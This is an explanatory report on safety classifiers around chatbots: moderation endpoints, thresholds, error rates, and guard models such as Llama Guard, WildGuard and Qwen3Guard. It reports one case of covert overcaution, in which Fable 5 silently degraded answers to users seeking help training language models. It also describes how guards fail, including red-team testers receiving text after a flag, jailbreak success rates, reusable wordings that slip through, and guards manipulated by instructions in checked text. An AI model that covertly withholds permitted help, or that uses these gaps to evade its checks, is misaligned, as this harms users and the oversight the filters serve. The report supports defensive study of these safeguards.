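# Input and output safety classifiers around chatbots: how they work, what they cost and what they leave unchanged

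## What is a safety classifier around a chatbot?

A safety classifier reads what a user sends to a chatbot, what the chatbot answers, or both, and labels the text as allowed or not allowed. It works separately from the language model that writes the answers. Companies add classifiers because models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes answer them anyway, and a second system can catch some of what gets through. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers increasingly study and deploy systems that combine safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitors.

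Developers can add such a check by sending text to a moderation endpoint, a hosted service that returns harm scores, or by running a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to judge text against a written list of hazards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains its "constitutional classifiers" on synthetic examples generated from written rules. The public uses the wrapped system, which consists of the main model, its classifiers and the rule for what happens after a flag. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described the classifiers as "separate AI systems" that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding.

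### One message, from prompt to delivery

Suppose a user types, "How much paracetamol is too much for an adult?" A nurse, a worried parent, or someone at risk of self-harm might ask this.

The chatbot's software first assembles the input for the main model, which usually includes the typed question, the earlier conversation and a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer). It may also include files or search results. An input check scores this material before the main model writes anything. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks on two of its models cover memory, connected services, web results and files, so a passage in an uploaded document can trigger a flag even if the typed question is harmless.

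If the input passes, the main model generates an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. An output check scores the answer, either while the model is writing or once it has finished. If the score stays low, the software delivers the text. The paracetamol question would presumably pass both checks, since the packet carries the same information.

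The main model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, determine how it responds to any input. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights by continuing the training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model to decline harmful requests. A system prompt instead adds instructions to the input and leaves the weights unchanged, so removing it restores the earlier behaviour.

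A safety classifier works outside the main model's weights, though it often has weights of its own. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), for example, describes the company's classifiers as Claude models prompted or specially fine-tuned for detection. A developer can retrain, replace or switch off the classifier without changing the main model's weights. This is true even of an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations while the model writes but doesn't change them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post on the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, likewise describes trained-in refusals, system-level safety classifiers and offline detection as separate layers.

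Therefore, when a user sees a refusal, either the main model wrote it or the software put it in place of an answer, and the user cannot always tell which from the wording.

### The threshold rule

Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator turns the score into a decision by choosing a threshold. Let *x* be the input, *M(x)* the main model's answer, *s* the classifier's score between 0 and 1, and *t* the threshold. The wrapped system then follows this rule:

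- if *s* < *t*, the user receives *M(x)*;
- if *s* ≥ *t*, the user receives *A*, where *A* is a refusal, a fallback answer from a less capable model, or a warning.

With an input check, *s* depends only on *x*, and the main model may never run. With an output check, the main model produces *M(x)* before the system can withhold it. In both cases, the operator can change *t* or rewrite *A* without changing *M*.

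The surrounding software carries out the rule, and it can fail too. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) paid outside testers to break a system that stops an answer once the score crosses a threshold. In one report that looked like a complete success for the testers, the classifier had flagged the harmful text, but an implementation error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

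The action *A* varies in practice. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, explains that a blocked request comes back as a normal response marked as a refusal, usually with the policy area that triggered it. The developer can arrange for another model to answer the same request. In Anthropic's own apps, this fallback is on by default for the Opus 5 models, and a label shows which model answered. If a user turns it off, the conversation pauses instead. Anthropic blocks outright, with no fallback, any request that its classifiers flag as an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning.

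A flag can also lead to milder or harsher responses. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to generate spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the answer. This changes the main model's input but not its weights. Users who repeatedly violate the rules can receive warnings or lose their accounts. For Astra, OpenAI runs monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour, and a flag may pause a task until the user has reviewed the next action. An operator can also let the answer finish and send it to a human reviewer.

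Users do not always learn that a system has intervened. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts how, when Fable 5 came out, Anthropic silently lowered the quality of answers to people who asked for help with training frontier language models. After an outcry, it visibly switched them to an older model instead.

### What the check reads, and when

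A check on the prompt comes first and can save the computation needed to generate an answer, but it has to predict what that answer will contain. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in, even though nothing in the prompt suggests it will.

A check on the finished response can take the full text into account, but it may come too late. Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it, so the user may have read everything before the check is done. The operator can hold the answer back until then, but the user has to wait. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a developer can request moderation scores together with a generated answer, but if the answer is streamed, the scores arrive only after the full output is available.

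A streaming check scores the answer token by token and can stop it partway. But the beginning of an answer is often ambiguous. A sentence that opens with the first step of making a compound may continue as a textbook overview or as a usable procedure. Lenin and colleagues point out that a streaming check can therefore make two errors beyond the usual ones. It can stop an answer that would have remained harmless, or stop a harmful one after the damaging part has reached the reader. Their rule raises a flag, which then stays raised, if the probability of harm reaches 0.975 at any one token or 0.70 at two tokens in a row. The first condition can catch a very short harmful answer, and the second can catch a gradual drift into harm.

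Anthropic's API has cut off streamed answers in this way since the Claude 4 models, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. The company tells developers to discard the partial text they have received.

The fourth option is an exchange classifier, which scores the response together with the conversation that led to it. A reply such as "Yes, about twice that amount" is harmless or dangerous depending on the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses an exchange classifier for this reason. The classifier first scores the prompt alone, then keeps scoring the response in context as the main model writes it. An exchange check can therefore also be a streaming check, because "exchange" describes how much text the classifier reads and "streaming" describes when it reads it.

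A classifier that receives the whole exchange may still judge it by the prompt alone. When Lenin and colleagues trained a first version of their guard, nearly all the harmful answers in the training data were harmful from the first token, so the guard could score well without using the answer. They then tested it on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, and it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. They needed a second round of training on purpose-built examples to correct this.

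### Counting the errors

Four numbers measure how well a classifier sorts messages. In an invented example, careful readers have judged 20 of 1,000 messages harmful and the other 980 harmless. The classifier scores all 1,000, and the operator tries three thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful messages flagged (of 20) | Harmless messages flagged (of 980) | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Flag rate |
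|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19 | 98 | 95% | 10% | 16% | 11.7% |
| 0.6 | 16 | 24 | 80% | 2.4% | 40% | 4.0% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 50% | 0.2% | 83% | 1.2% |

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags, which is 16 of 20 at the middle threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 24 of 980. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 16 of 40. The flag rate is the share of all messages that the classifier flags, here 40 of 1,000.

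Raising the threshold never increases recall, the false positive rate or the flag rate, because every message that scores above a higher threshold also scores above a lower one. Precision usually rises, but not always. In the table, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 flags 96 fewer harmless messages but misses 9 more harmful ones. The operator has to decide whether that is a good trade, based on the harm a missed message could do.

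Precision also depends on how rare harmful messages are. If only 2 of the 1,000 messages were harmful, the same classifier at the middle threshold would still flag about 24 harmless ones and catch one or two harmful ones. Precision would fall from 40% to about 6%. Most people who ask a chatbot about medicines or computer security have ordinary reasons, so a classifier can have low precision on live traffic even if it misclassifies few messages.

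Operators often set a classifier's threshold by first deciding how many refusals they will accept. In several of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The acceptable flag rate also depends on what happens after a flag. In the system they built for production, a flag from the first classifier only sends the exchange to a second one that uses more compute. Over a month of live use, the first classifier escalated about 5.5% of traffic, while the system's final flag rate was 0.05% of queries. If both rates are per query, that is roughly 550 escalations and 5 refusals in every 10,000 queries.

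Published flag rates can use different units. The 0.05% is a share of queries. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that its safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many queries, so the two rates can't be compared directly. Neither measures how many of the flags were mistakes.

### Capability, knowledge and disposition

These measures describe the filter. Describing the model behind it takes three other terms, and the paracetamol question can illustrate all of them.

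A model's knowledge is the information in its weights that a suitable prompt can bring out, such as the maximum daily dose of paracetamol. Its capability is what it can do when somebody prompts it or sets it up to do its best. For example, given a list of cold remedies, it can add up the paracetamol they contain and find that the total exceeds the limit. Its disposition is what it tends to do in a given situation when nothing outside it intervenes, such as whether it tends to mention the overdose risk when a user with the same list asks only which remedy is cheapest.

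*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the distinction between capabilities and dispositions, which it calls "propensities". It defines a capability as an underlying property that explains success across tasks. In this account, more capability never hurts, but a propensity can be too weak or too strong. The paper's example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. An overcautious system takes the certain $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500, so both miss the best option even if they can do the arithmetic.

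A missing answer is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks an ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows from cognitive science the distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on one occasion, and warns that a failed test does not prove that a capacity is missing. A blocked answer is even weaker evidence, because an input classifier may have stopped the question before it reached the main model, or an output classifier may have withheld a complete answer.

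A chatbot may stop giving a bad answer because training changed what the model writes, or because a classifier intercepted the request or the answer. A classifier doesn't change the model, so the model can produce that answer again if the classifier is removed.

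## How does a moderation endpoint work?

A moderation endpoint scores text or images for harm but doesn't block anything itself. OpenAI has offered one since 2022, free but with rate limits. It has also published an account of how it built an early version.

### One call

Suppose someone types "how to shoplift" into a study app. Before the app passes the message to the main model, it sends a copy to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, where a separate classifier evaluates it. The reply contains a true-or-false field called "flagged" and, for each of 13 harm categories, a true-or-false value, a score between 0 and 1, and whether the score applies to the text, the image or both. For this message the "illicit" category should come back true, since OpenAI gives the same phrase as an example of it. The app then does what its developer programmed it to do, such as refuse, ask a human reviewer, or record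 the result and carry on.

OpenAI lists these categories:

| Subject | Categories | Covers images? |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | harassment; harassment/threatening | No |
| Hate | hate; hate/threatening | No |
| Illicit acts | illicit; illicit/violent | No |
| Self-harm | self-harm; self-harm/intent; self-harm/instructions | Yes |
| Sexual content | sexual | Yes |
| Sexual content about minors | sexual/minors | No |
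| Violence | violence; violence/graphic | Yes |

Six of the 13 categories cover images. If a developer sends an image without text, the endpoint returns 0 for the other seven. A screenshot of a racist message would therefore score 0 for hate because the classifier doesn't check images for hate, and a developer could mistake that score for evidence that the image is harmless.

### How OpenAI built the early classifier

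*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how an earlier classifier, which had eight categories and read only text, was built. The main difficulty was that harmful messages are rare. Among the sampled user prompts, 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful threats, so someone who reads 10,000 random prompts will find about four of the first kind and two of the second.

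The endpoint's developers started with a taxonomy, a written scheme of what counts as harmful. It had five broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and three severe subcategories, such as hateful content that calls for violence. It explicitly excluded some content, including sex education and hate speech that someone quotes to comment on it. It had no category for advice on committing crimes.

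People then labelled examples according to the scheme. The team held regular sessions on borderline cases and rewrote the instructions when labellers and auditors disagreed. To find mistakes, the team split the training data in two, trained a model on each half and had it score the other half. They marked an example as suspect if the model disagreed with the human label, then checked a random portion of the suspect examples. If more than 30% of that portion had the wrong label, people relabelled all the suspect examples.

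To find enough harmful examples, the team used the current version of the classifier to help choose what people would label next, a method called active learning. They drew a large random sample of real traffic, masked personal information and scored the sample. They then picked some examples at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. In a test of this method, they scored 500,000 messages in each of three rounds and chose about 2,000 each time for labelling. About 40% of the chosen messages were harmful in some way, compared with 3.4% when they chose at random. The share of hateful threats rose about 22-fold, but only from 0.03% to 0.67%.

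The team also wrote synthetic examples, partly to correct a bias. Earlier versions of the classifier had labeled the bare phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence, presumably because such words often appear in hateful training examples. The team filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a group of people, and labeled the result hateful, or an object such as a "black blanket", and labeled it safe. The classifier therefore could not do well by reacting only to the word "black" or only to the insult.

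The area under the precision-recall curve measures how well a classifier performs. The curve plots precision against recall at every possible threshold, so the area doesn't depend on choosing one. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the same as the share of harmful items in the test, which is close to 0 for rare harms. On real traffic, a classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples averaged 0.417 for hateful content. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised the average to 0.551.

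Real data made a larger difference than synthetic data. When Markov and colleagues also added 60,000 labelled messages from OpenAI's own traffic, the score for hateful content rose to 0.843. For self-harm, the synthetic examples raised the score only from 0.063 to 0.086, and the real messages then raised it to 0.621. Performance fell when the team added a large quantity of synthetic examples without checking their labels.

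The finished classifier was a small GPT model from the same family as the models it checked. Its last layer, which in a chatbot produces scores for the next word, was replaced with eight small output networks, one for each category. The classifier could therefore only return category scores.

### The 2024 model and the current documentation

OpenAI replaced that line of classifiers in September 2024 with one built on GPT-4o, a general model that reads text and images. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (OpenAI, 2024) announced image support and the two "illicit" categories, and reported a 42% improvement on OpenAI's internal test of 40 languages. Only about 5% of the earlier classifier's training examples were in languages other than English.

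According to the announcement, the scores would also be better calibrated. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 messages that score 0.7 in a category belong in it. The developer can then read a score as a probability, which makes it easier to choose a threshold.

The 2024 model is still in use. OpenAI's reference page for it, *omni-moderation*, lists no later version, and the company published a new information sheet for it in June 2026. That sheet, *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), reports an area under the precision-recall curve on a public test set of 0.950 for sexual content, 0.790 for hate, 0.747 for illicit advice and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. The classifier is therefore weaker in some categories that concern practical instructions than on sexual content. OpenAI took these measurements itself, on text alone, when the model came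 out.

A developer who requests scores together with a generated answer gets one set for the input and another for the output. OpenAI notes that "the model still generates normally", so the developer's code receives the full answer even when the scores are high, and the user gets that answer unless the code blocks it.

OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. One reason is that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject. If the main model declines to describe methods of self-harm and gives a helpline number, an app that blocks every flagged output might withhold the number too. The moderation step can also return an error instead of scores, so the developer has to decide in advance whether the app should then deliver the answer unchecked. If the main model uses tools (outside programs it can call),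 the check covers what it sends to them and what they return, as far as this appears in the conversation, but not the tools' names or descriptions.

### Two developers, one set of scores

Because the developer sets the policy, two products can treat the same message differently even if they use the same main model and endpoint. For example, a homework app for children and a fiction-writing tool for adults would receive the same scores for a message, but their developers could set different policies for acting on those scores.

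| Message | Score | Homework app | Fiction tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stabbing scene for a detective story | violence 0.82 | Threshold 0.50: blocks it | Threshold 0.95: answers |
| "I haven't eaten for three days and I deserve it" | self-harm 0.46 | Threshold 0.20: shows a helpline and alerts a teacher | Threshold 0.40: answers and shows a helpline |
| "How do shoplifters get past the alarms?" | illicit 0.64 | Threshold 0.40: blocks it | Threshold 0.90: answers |

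The homework app will also block some pupils who are writing about a battle for a history essay, and the fiction tool will answer some people who really do shoplift. A third developer might use only the "flagged" field, which applies OpenAI's cut-offs, and a fourth might never call the endpoint.

Thresholds can also go out of date. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the classifier behind the endpoint and warns that policies based on its scores may need recalibration. If a new version gave the stabbing scene a score of 0.96, the fiction tool would start blocking it even though the tool's own code hadn't changed.

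Outsiders can rarely see the thresholds a company has chosen, but the social network Bluesky has published the code of its moderation rules. Bluesky is not a chatbot, but it uses the same arrangement. An outside company, Hive, scores each image in about a hundred categories, and Bluesky's rules turn some of the scores into labels. For instance, a post gets the self-harm label only if the relevant score is at least 0.96. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful images that had slipped through. They took 336 images that Bluesky had labelled, found the most similar unlabelled image for each, and ran the unlabelled images through a reconstruction of Bluesky's system. The reconstruction had reproduced 92.6% of Bluesky's labels on the first set.

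The reconstruction left 289 of the similar images unflagged, and human annotators judged 36 of these harmful. Hive's classifier had given 22 of the 36 a score of at least 0.55 in a category that Bluesky uses, but below Bluesky's threshold. The other 14 had high scores only in categories that Bluesky's rules don't use. Lower thresholds could have caught the first 22, but would also have flagged more harmless images. Singh and colleagues found that about 90% of the automatic labels they checked were on posts that people agreed were harmful.

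### A filter that is on by default

OpenAI's moderation endpoint does nothing until a developer writes code to call it and act on the result. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, filters prompts and answers by default for every model except the speech-recognition model Whisper. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* describes the filter as a set of separate classifiers that run alongside the main model.

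These classifiers rate text as safe, low, medium or high severity in each of four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. By default, the filter blocks anything rated medium or above, and the developer's app receives an error that names the category. Further checks screen prompts for jailbreak attempts and answers for protected text or code. Developers can change these settings.

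A developer on Azure chooses among written descriptions of severity levels instead of setting a number. Microsoft places violent scenes in fiction at the low level if they don't glorify the violence, so the stabbing scene should pass by default in both the homework app and the fiction tool. Instructions for attacking a person are at the medium level, so the filter should block them.

Some messages could fit the descriptions of more than one level. Under self-harm, the low level includes personal experiences such as seeking professional help, while the medium level includes "personal experiences about self-harm/suicide". A user's message about a past suicide attempt could fit either. If the classifier rates it low, the main model can respond with support, but a medium rating returns an error to the app.

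### An independent test

OpenAI and Microsoft publish their category definitions, but outsiders have to measure how well the classifiers follow them. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services. They used four collections of text that people had labelled as hateful or not, with equal numbers of each. The table gives their results for two of them. Civil Comments contains longer comments with mostly open hate speech, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus focuses on stereotypes and implied hate.

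| Service | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Social Bias corpus: hateful texts missed | Social Bias corpus: harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8.1% | 7.5% | 25.1% | 12.9% |
| OpenAI | 25.6% | 17.1% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Perspective (Google) | 20.9% | 3.3% | 55.0% | 21.8% |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 28.1% | 20.4% | 42.0% | 32.0% |
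| Google Natural Language | 1.8% | 58.4% | 22.4% | 50.3% |

Google's Natural Language service missed almost no open hate speech, but it flagged more than half of the harmless comments. OpenAI's classifier missed about a quarter of the open hate speech and more than half of the implied hate speech. To find out why, Hartmann and colleagues measured how much each word contributed to the wrong decisions. Names of groups, such as "gay" or "jews", made harmless sentences more likely to be flagged, while positive words such as "lucky" and "health" made hateful sentences more likely to pass. Markov and colleagues had tried to train away this kind of error with their templates but admitted that they could not fully remove it.

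Different thresholds could have prevented some of the mistakes, because the services were often better at ranking hateful texts above harmless ones than at sorting them into two groups. Hartmann and colleagues recommended that providers give developers more guidance on setting thresholds.

The team collected these results between March and August 2024, before OpenAI released its current classifier, and tested an older Microsoft product than the Azure filter described above. The figures are therefore a poor guide to either company's service today. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found OpenAI's newer model harder to evade than its predecessor with small changes to hateful text, though the results varied with the texts and thresholds used.

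### What general categories miss

Better accuracy within the categories doesn't help with harms outside them. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the AI-testing company Giskard, collected 68 publicly reported failures of real chatbots and ran the conversations through ten moderation systems to see which failures they would have prevented. It reported a significant gap in protection. Misinformation was the most common problem, in more than a third of the incidents, and neither OpenAI's 13 categories nor Azure's four include it. If a shop's chatbot politely invents a refund policy, these endpoints have no category under which to flag the answer.

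Specialist technical help is harder to detect for a similar reason. Suppose a user asks why a bacterial culture stops growing after two days, and the main model suggests a different temperature and nutrient mix. The exchange contains no threat or insult and mentions no crime. A student with a failed experiment and someone trying to grow a pathogen might ask in the same words. The "illicit" category covers instructions for wrongdoing, but here the classifier would have to distinguish dangerous organisms and techniques from harmless ones and estimate how much the answer helps.

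A classifier that detects hostile language can miss openly harmful instructions. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a toxicity classifier flagged 3 of 1,040 answers to attack prompts, and none of the 48 that the researchers had labelled as successful attacks.

Lower thresholds would do little to help catch the bacterial culture example, because none of the 13 scores measures whether an answer gives useful help with a dangerous biological technique. Developers also can't train OpenAI's classifier to add one, because OpenAI doesn't support fine-tuning for it.

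## How do guard models such as Llama Guard work?

A guard model takes its list of hazards as part of its input, so a developer can change the list without retraining the model. Meta set this pattern in December 2023, when it released Llama Guard with downloadable weights. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued that moderation endpoints suited chatbots poorly because each enforced a fixed policy and none distinguished users' requests from chatbots' answers.

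### What the guard reads and writes

Llama Guard began as Llama 2 7B, a general language model with 7 billion parameters (another word for weights). Meta's researchers fine-tuned it to do one kind of task, which reaches it as a text in four parts. Here is an invented example, with three of the original six hazard categories:

| Part of the input | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Check the chatbot's answer for unsafe content |
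| Hazard list | O1: violence and hate; O2: sexual content; O3: criminal planning, each with a description of what is and isn't allowed |
| Conversation | A user asks how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth, and the chatbot suggests ironing it through brown paper |
| Output format | Write "safe" or "unsafe"; if unsafe, list the categories on a second line |

The guard should write "safe" and stop. If the chatbot had suggested stealing a new tablecloth from a shop, the guard should write "unsafe" and then "O3". The user's question would still be safe, so the developer runs the guard once on the question and once on the answer, changing a few words in the task line. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the input must leave out the answer when the guard checks a question, but must include the question when it checks an answer.

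To make the training data, Inan and colleagues took opening prompts from a public Anthropic dataset and had a Llama model write a mix of helpful answers and refusals. Meta's red team, which normally attacks the company's models to find weaknesses, then labelled the prompts and answers. This produced 13,997 examples, all in English, and three quarters went into training. The categories were very uneven, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about suicide and self-harm.

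### From a word to a score

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token it could write. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens in Llama Guard's vocabulary, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first token can serve as the score *s* in the threshold rule. If that probability is 0.30, the guard will normally write "safe", but a cautious developer with a threshold of 0.20 can still block the message. A developer who reads only the written word in effect uses a threshold of about 0.5.

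*ShieldGemma* (2024) describes a family of guards from Google that answer "Yes" or "No" to a question about one hazard at a time. Let *p*(Yes) and *p*(No) be the probabilities of the two answers. The score is then

*s* = (*p*(Yes)^(1/*T*) + *α*) / (*p*(Yes)^(1/*T*) + *p*(No)^(1/*T*) + 2*α*)

Raising *T* or *α* pulls the score towards 0.5, which makes the guard look less certain. Google's team used *T* = 1 and *α* = 0 in its tests, which reduces the formula to *p*(Yes) / (*p*(Yes) + *p*(No)). For example, if "Yes" has a probability of 0.57 and "No" has 0.38, the score is 0.57 / 0.95 = 0.60. The formula ignores the remaining 0.05, which is spread over other words. To get one score for several hazards, the team asked about each one and took the highest score.

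### How far an edited list works

OpenAI's early classifier had a separate output network for each category, so adding a category meant training a new network. In Llama Guard, a category is only a line of text. But a model trained on a single list of categories could learn to ignore the list and flag whatever resembled the unsafe training examples.

Inan and colleagues therefore varied the list of categories during training. In some examples they removed categories that the text did not violate. In others they removed every category that it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers. The guard could then do well only by comparing the text with the list it had received.

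The paracetamol question shows why a developer might want to edit the list. The default list in recent versions includes "specialized advice", which covers medical advice, so the guard could flag an answer that gives the maximum daily dose. The developer of a pharmacy's chatbot could delete that category or rewrite it to allow information printed on the packet.

Llama Guard's training included examples with categories removed from its list, but how it handles added categories depends on how well it generalises. Inan and colleagues tested this on 1,680 texts that OpenAI had labelled under its own categories. With its original list, Llama Guard's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.837. Switching to OpenAI's categories, with short descriptions, raised this to 0.847, and adding two to four examples per category raised it to 0.872, slightly above the 0.856 of OpenAI's own classifier.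 Llama Guard achieved most of this performance with its original list, presumably because the two lists overlap.

In this test, Llama Guard only had to decide whether a text was unsafe. It did worse when it also had to name the right category, partly because it had not been trained to distinguish between hate, hateful calls for violence and violence in general. It also did worse on ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts. Given a suitable list of categories, it scored 0.626 there, compared with 0.945 on prompts from its own test set. Fine-tuning helped it adapt to ToxicChat. With a fifth of the training examples, it performed about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of them.

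Adding a category doesn't give the guard new information. A shop could add "invented refund policies" to the list, but the guard would need access to the real policy to detect a false one. NVIDIA's hosted copy of the Llama Guard 4 model card warns that judging defamation, intellectual property and election claims may require up-to-date facts. It recommends more complex systems for products where these hazards matter most.

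### From Llama Guard to Llama Guard 4

Meta's Llama Guard 3 covers eight languages, according to Microsoft's catalogue page *Llama Guard 3 8B*, and a separate version with 11 billion parameters accepts images. Llama Guard 4, released in 2025, handles text and images in one model with 12 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

Meta made Llama Guard 4 by cutting down a larger model, Llama 4 Scout. Certain layers of Scout contain one shared group of weights that processes every token and 16 others that each process only some tokens. Meta kept the shared group, removed the other 16, and fine-tuned the rest on data from the Llama Guard 3 models and new examples. The hazard list has grown from six categories in the first Llama Guard to 14, which now include privacy, defamation, false information about voting, and attempts to abuse a tool that runs code.

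Meta does not appear to have released a successor to Llama Guard 4. In March 2026 Meta still called it "our latest safeguard model" in its documentation, and it was the newest Llama Guard in an August 2026 comparison in *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026).

Meta tested Llama Guard 4 in-house as an output filter. The table gives the results, with row labels from Hugging Face, which distributes the model. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high.

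| Test material | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Change in recall from Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% | 61% | +4 points |
| Text in seven other languages | 43% | 3% | 51% | −2 points |
| One image | 41% | 9% | 38% | +10 points |
| Several images | 61% | 9% | 52% | +20 points |

The 20-point gain overstates the improvement, because the older model can take only one image and was given only the last of several. In languages other than English, the guard misses more harmful answers but also flags fewer harmless ones. A lower threshold for those languages might therefore catch some of the harmful answers it misses.

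At 69% recall, about 31 of every 100 unsafe English answers the main model writes will reach users. A guard with that recall is useful as a second layer behind a model that already refuses most harmful requests, but it is weak protection on its own. People who want a harmful answer can also try again. If the guard had an independent 69% chance of catching each of three unsafe answers, it would catch all three only about a third of the time. In practice the chances aren't independent, and a user who finds a wording that gets through can probably reuse it.

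The false positives could be a bigger problem in daily use. If a chatbot writes 100,000 answers a day and 100 are unsafe, then at Meta's measured rates the guard would block 69 unsafe answers and about 11,000 harmless ones. The false positive rate on ordinary conversation may be much lower than 11%, since it depends on how closely the harmless answers resemble harmful ones.

The English, image and multi-image figures are averages that give 13 hazard categories equal weight, so they can hide large differences between categories. Microsoft's catalogue page *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision* lists F1 scores from 0.698 for child exploitation to 0.995 for indiscriminate weapons. The choice of test affects scores at least as much. Meta's results for Llama Guard 4 imply that Llama Guard 3 11B Vision scored only about 30% on single images in the newer test.

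A deployer can also use the guard as an input filter. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering inputs reduced safety violations more than filtering outputs did, but it also raised the refusal rate more. An input filter blocks every prompt it classifies as unsafe, including ones the main model would have answered safely. Because the guard is itself a language model, instructions in the text it checks may manipulate it, whether it filters inputs or outputs.

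### Other open guards

Other developers have changed the training data, the form of the verdict and the size of the model. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, trained a 7-billion-parameter guard on 86,759 examples that included many jailbreak attempts and their harmless counterparts. It predicts whether a prompt is harmful, whether a response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. When they used it to moderate a chat model, the success rate of jailbreak attacks fell from 79.8% to 2.4%.

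Liu and colleagues compared WildGuard with several other guards on public benchmarks. These are some of their F1 scores:

| Guard | Harmful prompts | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 68.8 | 65.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 65.5 | 64.4 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 77.8 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B), strict | 76.5 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B), loose | 83.7 | 79.1 |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | 81.0 | 81.0 |
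| REALGUARD (8B) | 82.8 | 81.6 |

Llama Guard 4 scores slightly lower than Llama Guard 3 in this table, although its F1 was 8 points higher in Meta's English test. Each benchmark defines harm in its own way, and a guard loses points when it correctly applies a different definition. Meta gives this mismatch as its reason for not publishing comparisons with competitors. The table is therefore better evidence of how well each guard fits these benchmarks than of how well it would work under a particular developer's policy.

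Some guard models reason before they give a verdict. GuardReasoner writes about 270 tokens of reasoning on average, which improves on WildGuard's scores but makes each check much slower. REALGUARD does most of its reasoning in its internal states instead of in words, and a second model can write an explanation if an auditor wants one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, reasons about a written policy that the developer supplies at run time. This extends the idea of Llama Guard's editable list, since the policy can spell out definitions and exceptions at length. But a guard can score well on these benchmarks without reasoning. Qwen3Guard-Gen writes only a short verdict and, in its loose setting, beats both GuardReasoner and REALGUARD on prompts.

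Qwen3Guard, from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, comes in two forms. The one in the table classifies complete texts, and the other checks a response as it streams. Qwen3Guard also has a third label, "controversial", for content that some policies allow and others forbid. The strict setting counts this content as unsafe, and the loose setting counts it as safe. Switching the same 8B model from strict to loose raises its F1 score on prompts by about 7 points and lowers it on responses by about 2.

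*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, fast guard with 0.3 billion parameters. It is an encoder, a model that reads a whole text at once and produces no words. The developer places the possible labels before the text, each with a marker in front of it. After one pass, a small network converts the model's internal state at each marker into a score. The guard can therefore check for 14 kinds of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies at the same time.

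GLiGuard averaged an F1 of 87.7 on five sets of prompts, compared with 88.0 for WildGuard and 82.5 for Llama Guard 4. (WildGuard and Llama Guard 4 score higher here than in Liu and colleagues' comparison because the benchmarks and averaging differ.) GLiGuard was trained on WildGuard's training data, so its score doesn't show that a model this small could do as well without examples from a larger project. Developers can choose which of its supported labels to use, but Zaratiana and colleagues do not claim that it can apply an entirely new policy.

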